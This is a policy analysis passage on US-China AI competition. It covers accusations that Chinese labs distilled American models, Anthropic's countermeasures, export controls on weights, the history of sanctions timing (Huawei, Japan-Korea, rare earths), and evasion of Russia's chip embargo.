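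OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. Google has also complained that distillation helps rivals reproduce advanced capabilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives figures for five of them. The periods differ, so the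 last column gives the totals as daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

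The US government supports the accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of such campaigns in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory and called distillation "the critical core" of their AI model development.

Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek had released R1 by January 2025, and the oldest Claude model on the list came out the following month. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The models they say Moonshot distilled include one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, whose license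 lets anyone train on its outputs. These problems are reasons not to rely on the advisory for how much distillation contributed to any one model, though they don't disprove the accusation.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek denied in 2025 that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It said V3's initial training text came from ordinary web pages and electronic books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper covered Anthropic's accusation against the company in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who defended distillation as a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back. China's commerce ministry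 called the American government's claims "groundless and legally unsound".

Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and the security agencies report that MiniMax used Claude for everyday programming. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained student models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. A student trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Opus 4.8 itself scores 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*.

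The result shows that the full reasoning is valuable to a distiller. It doesn't show how much of the gap distillation closed, which depends on how good the student was beforehand:

share of gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

The starting score isn't reported. If it was 60%, the full reasoning closed 71% of the gap and the summaries closed 41%. If it was 70%, they closed 56% and 10%. The test also covers only one benchmark, which is public, and followers tend to look better on public benchmarks than on unpublished ones.

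Other evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation is an obvious possible explanation for how laboratories with so much less computing stay within months of the frontier, but published methods and skilled researchers help too.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argued that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That was reasonable, since 150,000 is less than a fifth of the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment. By July, however, Anthropic was attributing nearly six times as many exchanges to DeepSeek every day.

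*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, takes a middle position. It credits Chinese laboratories with good researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models, but argues that distillation shortens the costly last step from a strong base model to one near the frontier. This fits thezvi's judgment that Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in the first stage. The security agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Sequoia also notes that American developers of open-weight models have no lawful way to learn from the best closed ones. That may be one reason Amazon's Ergo was further behind than K3.1 Pro despite Amazon's better access to chips.

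A laboratory that didn't distill would make a useful comparison. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance also has more money and chips than most Chinese laboratories, so comparing it with them wouldn't isolate the effect of distillation.

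A distilled model can match or surpass its teacher, because it can learn from several teachers and then improve through its own reinforcement learning. The White House memo said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

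### Does distillation excuse the chip controls?

Anthropic argues that much of China's AI progress comes from distilling American models, and that people are wrong to take this progress as proof that chip controls have failed. It says large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too.

The first part is plausible, though there is too little evidence to say how much of the progress it explains. The second part is weaker. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, Claude generated about 300 billion tokens in three months. About 35 H800s could have generated that many at the speed of DeepSeek's service in February 2025. Training a model the size of V3 on those tokens would take about 2% of the computing used to train V3, or less than three days on the 758 H100s that November's rule allows. Longer exchanges would raise these figures,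 but distillation would still take far less computing than training a model from scratch.

Chip controls therefore do little to stop distillation, but they still limit the base models that Chinese laboratories can train and the reinforcement learning that may follow. In practice, help from distillation is also hard to separate from help from chips. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that American officials believe DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, while the White House and leading American laboratories also accuse the company of distillation.

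### Closing the route

Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The company restricts access to Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that try to extract it, and has closed tens of thousands of accounts. On September 24 it resumed charging for some blocked requests. 许 reports that turning distillers away cost Anthropic meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, and that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests are blocked.

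Anthropic calls its evidence early, and the company can count only the distillation it detects. Distillers may also turn to developers with weaker defenses, which is why Anthropic wants others to adopt similar measures. At its earlier pace, Alibaba would still have collected about 1.5 million exchanges over three months even if 99% had been blocked. That is nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although the exchanges would be less useful without the full reasoning.

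OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train outside models, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported in late November. The changes do not ban all such training. A company that already ignores the terms has little reason to obey stricter ones, so the new limits may mostly affect developers who follow the rules.

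Keeping a model from the public for longer is probably more effective. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Distillers therefore lose almost no time once a model is on sale, but they can't learn from one that only its developer and a few approved organizations can use. If Anthropic waits three months before selling a model, distillers have to wait three months too. But holding models back costs the developer revenue, and a competitor may release something similar first.

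If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese laboratories should fall further behind now that Anthropic has made distillation harder. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. But the remote-access rule took effect five weeks after Anthropic announced its results, so either the rule or Anthropic's measures could explain a delay.

### The American control on model weights

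The United States has written an export control specifically for model weights only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered American developers' closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it could also cover such models trained by foreign companies on American-controlled chips.

The controls exempted published weights. American export law generally doesn't cover publicly available information, and BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks at the time. CSIS pointed out that this gave foreign developers a reason to publish their weights, since doing so would free them from American control. The exemption also left the models that matter most to the substitution argument uncontrolled.

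The rule also did not try to stop foreigners from using controlled models. BIS set conditions for trusted companies that wanted to build large data centers abroad. The conditions allowed these companies to sell a model's answers, or computing power for inference, so customers could have used a model while its weights stayed secure. BIS said it would prohibit such sales only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

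The security conditions were meant to prevent theft. If enough data could pass through a connection to copy a controlled model's weights within six months, the operator had to limit it to a narrow programming interface. For a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, the limit works out as:

10¹² bytes ÷ 182 days ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is about 16,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. DeepSeek's service averaged 1.9 million tokens a second in February 2025, so any large commercial service would have needed the narrow interface. But distillers send their questions through that interface like other customers, so the conditions offered little protection against them.

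The control on model weights never took effect. BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply and formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Restoring it would do little about substitution, because American companies already guard their best weights and an American rule can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it trained in China.

### If Chinese companies publish less

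The supply of strong open-weight models depends mainly on a few Chinese companies, and they don't release the weights of every model. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its September 2025 flagship, and ByteDance has kept its strongest Doubao models closed.

Publishing a model's weights brings a company users and a reputation, but it also lets competitors sell the same model. A company short of chips has an extra reason to publish, because customers can then run the model on their own hardware. The chip controls may therefore encourage Chinese companies to release open-weight models, though this incentive would weaken if they got enough chips to serve all their users themselves.

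Beijing may also gain more say over AI exports. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

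The exemption protects models whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3, but doesn't clearly protect the next flagship before its release. Even simplified licensing could let Beijing delay or refuse a release.

If developers stopped publishing model weights, China would lose less than other countries. Moonshot would still have its own weights and could run them with as much inference as its chips allowed. Smaller Chinese developers would lose more than Moonshot, since they build on other companies' models and can distill them without breaking terms of use. Outside China, a government or criminal group that can't train its own models would have to rely on the last ones published.

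Those models would keep working, but they would need more and more inference to match newer ones. If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year, an unchanged model falls behind by 0.78 orders of magnitude of training compute each year. At the earlier exchange rate of 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, catching up would take about 10 times as much inference after one year and about 100 times as much after two. Larger training runs would widen the gap further, and on many tasks extra inference would stop helping before the old model caught up. An old model would remain useful for a fixed task, such as attacking software that nobody has updated.

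A slowdown is more likely than a complete stop, and it may have begun. EconoTimes reports that Moonshot may go from one major release every six months to one every 12 months or longer. An open model's average lag is its lag at release plus half the time between releases, so going from six months to 12 would add three months, unless another company published a comparable model in the meantime.

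## Gradual and sudden restrictions: Huawei, South Korea and rare earths

The US government has tightened its chip controls in steps, and Chinese companies have used the time between steps to buy what they expected to lose access to, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Researchers who study economic sanctions have long argued about whether a government (the "sender") should impose the full measure on its target at once or tighten it in steps.

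### What a warning is worth

A warning helps the target twice, because it can stockpile and can start work on substitutes earlier. Suppose a company needs T months to develop a substitute and normally keeps enough supplies for S months. It gets N months of warning, and during that time it buys r times as much as it uses. The shortage then lasts:

shortage in months = T − S − r × N

If T is 48 and S is 2, a company with no warning faces a shortage of 46 months. If it has a year's warning and buys twice its usual amount during that year, the shortage falls to 22 months.

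Iacoviello (2025) adds in *International Economic Sanctions* that slow escalation can suggest the sender lacks commitment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) also advised senders to do serious damage immediately.

The case for gradual restrictions depends on what the target does with its remaining access. A company that can still buy most of what it needs has less reason to pay for an inferior substitute. The country imposing the restrictions can also still threaten further ones, gives the target less cause to retaliate, and has time to recruit allies. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for Chatham House, want governments to plan from the start how they would escalate, adjust their goals or ease off. The German research institute GIGA argues that easing sanctions gradually, with clear milestones, can encourage small changes in the target country. But this advice is about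 ending sanctions, and it doesn't imply that they should also begin gradually.

### A century of sanctions

The best-known argument for speed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which advises governments to "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw". The book covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. About a third were successes by its definition, which required that the sender achieve at least part of its goal and that the sanctions contribute substantially.

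| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost to the target, all goals | 3.3% of national income | 1.6% |
| Average length, all goals | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |
| Average cost, when the goal was to weaken a military | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Average length, when the goal was to weaken a military | 6.2 years | 11.7 years |

The cost figures leave out the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which were far more damaging than any others.

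These averages support costly sanctions more clearly than sudden ones, because they don't compare measures imposed all at once with measures imposed gradually. The difference in length is especially hard to interpret because a sender usually lifts sanctions once they have worked, so successes will be shorter even if speed makes no difference. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that long sanctions attract countries willing to help the target, and that this help makes the sanctions last longer. Episodes with such help lasted over 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest. Support for the advice also depends on the choice of statistical model, since most of the relationships behind an earlier edition's recommendations are insignificant in a different one.

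Dashti-Gibson, Davis and Radcliff (1997), in *On the Determinants of the Success of Economic Sanctions*, used an earlier version of the same data, covering 1914 to 1989, to estimate how several factors changed the odds of success, including the cost to the target and how long the sanctions were in force. When the sender wanted to destabilize a government, that government's stability at the start mattered most. For other goals, financial sanctions worked best. This result is not encouraging for chip controls, which restrict trade.

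Newer work uses the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) in *Economic Sanctions*. They report that complete trade sanctions succeed more often than partial ones. But the database doesn't record individual products or industries, so it can't show whether a ban on one product works better when imposed all at once.

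Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, used the database to compare trade between countries before, during and after sanctions. Complete trade sanctions cut trade between the countries imposing them and their targets by 58% on average. Trade rebounded above its old level after sanctions that lasted six years or less, but showed little sign of recovering after longer ones. The chip controls entered their fifth year in October 2026, so if the same pattern applies to them, American suppliers could still win back many Chinese customers, but not for much longer. The comparison is loose, because long sanctions often accompany wars and other lasting disputes, which also reduce trade.

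The evidence on warnings is mixed. Between 1960 and 2009, trade tended to rise after one country threatened another with sanctions, possibly because companies stockpiled. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found the opposite for Russia after 2022. Shipments of many goods fell months before the goods were sanctioned, and shipments of some goods that were never sanctioned fell too. A warning apparently helps the target if suppliers rush to sell and hurts it if they leave early. Nvidia has generally tried to keep selling to China for as long as the rules allowed.

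### Threats that never become sanctions

All studies of imposed sanctions face a selection problem. If a government gives in to the threat of sanctions, none are imposed. The sanctions in these studies therefore fall mostly on targets that had already decided to resist.

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, measured the effect using 195 disputes in which the United States demanded changes to another country's trade barriers, labor standards or environmental rules. American law requires officials to announce such threats, so they leave a record even when they work.

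| Subject of the dispute | Significant concessions after a threat alone | Significant concessions after sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labor standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The success rate was 42% for imposed sanctions alone, but 59% for all 195 disputes. Felbermayr and colleagues report a similar correction for foreign-policy disputes. Sanctions work in about a quarter of cases in some large samples, but targets change their policies in over half of cases when researchers also count threats.

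A sender that always acts without warning gives up these easy successes. Drezner's theory also implies that they are rare between rivals. Two countries that expect more conflict will fear that any concession weakens them in the next dispute, so they tend to reach a long deadlock. This pattern fits the United States and China better than it fits countries in a dispute over fishing nets.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, analyzed threatened and imposed sanctions separately, using many versions of their statistical model. The two factors consistently associated with success were high costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions. It is hard to achieve both quickly because, as Hufbauer and colleagues point out, ambitious sanctions usually need allies, and persuading them takes time.

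### How much a supplier can demand

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have modeled where the power to coerce comes from. In their model, a dominant country threatens to cut off foreign buyers unless they make a concession. A buyer gives in if the concession costs less than losing the supply, so the most the dominant country can demand is equal to the buyer's loss. In a standard version of the mathematics, losing suppliers that account for a share s of spending on some input multiplies the input's effective cost by:

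(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. It must be greater than 1, and it usually rises as they get more time to adapt. The values of 2 and 5 below are only examples.

| Share the dominant country controls | Cost multiplied by, if substitution is hard (σ = 2) | Cost multiplied by, if substitution is easy (σ = 5) |
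|---|---|---|
| 97% | 33 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Most of the power comes from controlling the last few percent of the market. If buyers get 10% of their supplies elsewhere instead of 3%, the loss in the first column falls by more than two-thirds. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger conclude that countries can protect themselves well by diversifying a few key inputs, without giving up much trade.

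The model supports arguments for both sudden and gradual restrictions. A cut-off does the most damage immediately, while σ is low. But buyers who expect one will pay for alternatives in advance, so a supplier that wants to keep its power has reason not to use cut-offs often. The restrictions on Huawei, South Korea and rare earths show how quickly buyers can find those alternatives.

### Huawei, 2019 to 2020

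In May 2019, BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of organizations that need a license to receive American goods. It then issued a temporary license for some dealings with Huawei and kept extending it until August 2020. The listing didn't cover most chips made abroad, so TSMC continued to make the processors Huawei designed for its phones. In May 2020, BIS extended the license requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. It allowed 120 days for chips already in production. In August, it closed Huawei's remaining route, buying similar chips designed by other companies. TSMC's deliveries to Huawei ended in mid-September, 16 months after the listing.

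Huawei used the time to build up its inventories, which rose in value by 73% during 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion). By its own account, it bought $18.7 billion of goods from American companies that year, up from $11 billion in 2018. Its revenue kept growing until the end of 2020.

As its stocks of chips ran down, Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from 891 billion to 637 billion yuan. Its phone shipments went from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper Honor brand to keep that business alive. In August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last delivery, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

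The steps postponed the damage by more than a year but didn't prevent it, because Huawei could stockpile chips far more quickly than China could build a replacement for TSMC. A stock of phone processors also loses value as competitors release better ones. If BIS had acted against TSMC's deliveries in May 2019, Huawei would probably have suffered earlier and for longer. Even after the last step, American officials approved licenses for $61 billion in sales to Huawei, mostly of less sensitive products, between November 2020 and April 2021.

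Washington got no major concession from Beijing but had some success with allies. Britain cited the May 2020 rule when it decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, because it could no longer be sure which chips the equipment would contain. But the sanctions also turned Huawei, previously one of TSMC's largest customers, into the most important customer and sponsor of China's own chip industry. That effort produced the Ascend chips that now run Chinese models.

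### Japan and South Korea, 2019

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced that in three days its exporters would need a separate license for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimide. Approval could take up to 90 days. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls, but South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labor during the Second World War.

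South Korea bought more than 90% of its imported photoresists and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride is corrosive and doesn't keep well, so chipmakers had only small stocks. If suddenness were enough to make a sanction effective, Japan's restrictions on these exports should have worked.

Japan's restriction did little direct damage, because Japan approved its first shipment in early August and chip production continued. But it alarmed South Korea enough to start a search for substitutes. The South Korean government put about 2 trillion won ($1.7 billion) into materials, parts and equipment in its 2020 budget. SK Materials began mass production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride gas in June 2020, within a year of the announcement, and Soulbrain, another Korean company, expanded its output of the liquid form. Imports of hydrogen fluoride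 from Japan fell from $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020.

Photoresists were much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. They are complex mixtures that a chipmaker has to test for months in its own production process. Japan still supplied about three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022. Advanced chips are more like photoresists in this respect.

The measure hurt Japan in other ways. South Korean consumers boycotted its products, and the number of South Korean visitors to Japan fell from 7.5 million in 2018 to 5.6 million in 2019. The South Korean government complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and almost ended an agreement to share military intelligence. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed that a Korean foundation pay the victims. The proposal was close to what Japan wanted, but it came nearly four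 years after the restrictions began and resulted more from a change of government in Seoul than from a shortage of chemicals.

### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. In 2010, China mined about 97% of the world's supply. That July it cut its export quota for the year by about 40%. In September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands, and traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. Chinese officials denied ordering a halt, and its extent is still disputed. Japan released the captain within days, though China was also pressuring it in other ways.

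Prices of several rare earths outside China rose about tenfold by the summer of 2011. They then collapsed because manufacturers used less of the metals and new mines opened. Japan put $250 million into the Australian mining company Lynas, and over the next decade Japan's dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90% to about 60%. The WTO ruled against China's export quotas in 2014, and China abolished them.

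China's competitors also suffered when prices fell. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Most refining stayed in China, so Beijing could restrict exports again 15 years after its first restrictions.

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs, China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The requirement applied immediately. China's magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki interrupted production of one of its car models in Japan. Within three months, the United States had agreed to lift new restrictions on several exports to China, including chip-design software, and China had agreed to approve licenses faster. Magnet exports were back above their earlier level by August.

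China imposed its restrictions suddenly and then controlled supply carefully. It reportedly limited many licenses for American manufacturers to six months and warned companies not to build up large stocks. Buyers could keep their factories running but could not store enough to protect themselves from the next cut-off.

Substitution will still take years. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years to protect it from cheap Chinese exports. The company planned to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. China therefore gained quick concessions but will have less leverage later, a trade that looks good for Beijing until the factories are finished.

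### Sudden rules with gradual effects

The American chip rules have usually taken effect within days or weeks. That was sudden for any one chip, but the restrictions on chips as a whole were gradual, because Nvidia could see from each published threshold what it could still sell. The October 2022 limit on links between chips, for example, was 600 gigabytes per second, and by November Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips by August 2023, two months before BIS restricted the A800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the new limits.

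Allies moved more slowly still. The United States restricted chipmaking machines in October 2022, but the Dutch and Japanese versions came into force only in the summer and autumn of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 29% in 2023. Chinese factories used the delay to buy machines, which is partly why SMIC could later make Ascend chips. Hufbauer and colleagues describe this conflict between speed and cooperation. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* notes that American and European leaders have usually chosen to build a coalition first.

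Washington has also reversed itself repeatedly, most visibly over the H20 and H200 chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access partly reversed an earlier loosening of controls. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored license requirements for advanced chips bound for several groups of countries. The rule was more sudden than most, taking effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection.

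Reversals lose much of the benefit of both approaches, because Chinese companies get chips during each pause but keep working on substitutes. Cheap and reliable imports can ruin new competitors, as Molycorp found, though Beijing can prevent this by telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

### The affiliates rule

BIS tried a sudden measure in September 2025, and China forced it to retreat. The Entity List applies to named organizations, so a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Holdings were added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was also covered.

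China responded on October 9 with much broader controls on rare earths. They covered five more metals and would have required licenses even for some products made outside China with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of the month, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both sides' measures for a year. The Affiliates Rule stopped applying on November 10, after about six weeks in force.

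BIS had estimated that suspending the rule would reduce license applications by only 245 in a year. That number probably understates the rule's importance, since many exporters would have stopped selling to the affected companies without applying. Still, China was willing to threaten a large part of world manufacturing over the rule.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), filed four days earlier, extended it to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the trade truce. China likewise extended by two months its suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and of trade and investment bans on 11 others, according to Xinhua's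 *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) traces the agreement to talks in New York and Washington in September.

If nobody extends the truce again, the American and Chinese measures will return at about the same time in January. By then, Chinese companies will have had 14 months to stockpile or to rearrange their ownership so that listed companies hold less than half, so the American rule would be much weaker than it was in its first week.

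### Delay instead of concessions

Most sanctions research measures whether the target gave the sender what it wanted. The chip controls are mainly meant to delay China, and China could concede little that would end them. Iacoviello notes that few people expect the United States to lift its restrictions on advanced chipmaking technology, whatever China does. In his account, a target that thinks sanctions are permanent has no reason to comply and a strong reason to invest in adapting.

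The closest category in Hufbauer's data is sanctions meant to weaken a country's military. Ten of 32 such cases from 1914 to 2014 (31%) succeeded. But the category includes the blockades of the two world wars, and the scores are little help in judging delay. A control that holds a country back for three years and then stops working may look like a failure in a study of concessions, even though it achieved much of what the country that imposed it wanted. Judged by delay, the last steps against Huawei did fairly well.

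Threats are also less useful when Washington wants delay rather than a concession. A successful threat can win a concession without a sanction, but when the aim is delay, it mostly gives Chinese companies a reason to start buying. Bargaining power matters less too, so the case for sudden action is stronger for chips than general research on sanctions suggests. But retaliation remains a serious problem. China used rare-earth controls to get Washington to suspend a restriction meant to serve national security, and Beijing has good reason to try this again.

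Chips also differ from chemicals and metals in that they aren't used up. South Korean factories would have stopped within months without hydrogen fluoride, while a Chinese data center could keep using its old chips and run better models on them as developers publish new weights. Even a perfect and sudden ban would therefore take effect only as other countries added computing power. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China and doubles it in a year while China's stays the same, the ratio becomes 14 to 1.

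## Russia's chip imports after 2022: evasion and substitution measured

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies began blocking most sales to Russia of chips and other goods that its weapons makers need. Economists have since tracked the trade through customs records and prices, and Ukrainian investigators have taken apart missiles and drones to identify the parts inside. Most of the restricted goods are far cheaper and simpler than AI chips, but this is the best-measured chip embargo and gives the clearest view of how much gets past a broad coalition's controls.

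### Who took part and what they restricted

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows the trade for the KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics. The coalition it describes consists of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and six other countries. China, India and Turkey did not join. American law also covered many chips made abroad with American technology.

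The main members agreed on a "common high priority" list of 50 types of goods in six tiers. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits for precision-guided weapons. Only a few countries can make these circuits, and Russia is not one of them. The lower tiers cover radio and navigation electronics, simpler components, bearings, optics and the machines that make these goods.

The embargo surprised most traders, but the Russian government had chosen the date of the invasion and could prepare. Russian buyers spent about $20 million a month on Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands in 2021, but $63 million that December, apparently to build a stockpile.

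### How far imports fell

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, had access to Russian customs records through 2023. Many things changed in Russia when the war began, so they did not simply compare imports before and after. They calculated:

effect = change in sanctioned imports − change in comparable unsanctioned imports

On this measure, Russia's imports of sanctioned products from countries that had banned their sale fell by 55%, and the drop was 72% at the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from friendly countries rose by almost 150%, which made up for about half of the loss. Total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%.

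Other estimates differ widely. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that Russia had fully replaced the lost volume of most priority products by 2023. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* covered only Tier 1 chips and found a large and lasting fall in imports.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned products, Russian customs records through 2023 | 27% lower |
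| Risinger and colleagues | Value of priority goods, as reported by the sellers' countries, through 2025 | more than 50% lower for an extended period |
| *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* | Tier 1 chips, United Nations trade data, 2022 and 2023 | 50 to 67% lower |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Volume of each priority product, 2023 compared with 2021 | loss fully replaced for 73% of products |

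The first three results are easier to reconcile with one another than with the last. Emlinger and Lefebvre weight every product category equally, so roller bearings count as much as processors. They also measure volume, which stays the same when a ton of poor parts replaces a ton of good ones. The KSE Institute's figures err in the other direction, overstating the fall because some sellers' countries report too little. The true fall for priority goods as a whole may therefore be less than half. The fall was probably large for the most advanced chips, since the studies that look at them separately agree on this.

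Egorov and colleagues found that revenue fell by 14% at Russian companies that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned, and by about 20% at those in science and technology. The yearly value of their government contracts fell by 31%. Their competitors did not make up the difference.

### Rerouted goods and Chinese replacements

A Russian factory that loses its German supplier can buy the same part through a trader in Hong Kong, or buy a Chinese part instead. The embargo does more damage in the second case if the Chinese part is worse.

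*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) separated evasion from substitution using the trademarks that Russian customs officers record for each shipment. Direct sales of Western brands fell by about 70%. For industrial goods and goods with both civilian and military uses, traders in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the loss with the same Western brands. Brands from neutral countries replaced another 23 to 40%, leaving 40 to 57% unreplaced. The neutral traders' share of Western-brand imports began to rise in the second month and leveled off near 40% in mid-2023.

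Egorov and colleagues find instead that rerouting explains almost all of the extra imports from friendly countries, and that real replacement was small. They may find little replacement partly because they compare sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones. If China began selling Russia more of everything, the increase would not show up as replacement.

China's share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to around 75% in 2023, and has since stayed between 75 and 85%, according to a later edition of the tracker (Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*). How well Chinese goods filled the gap depended on the product:

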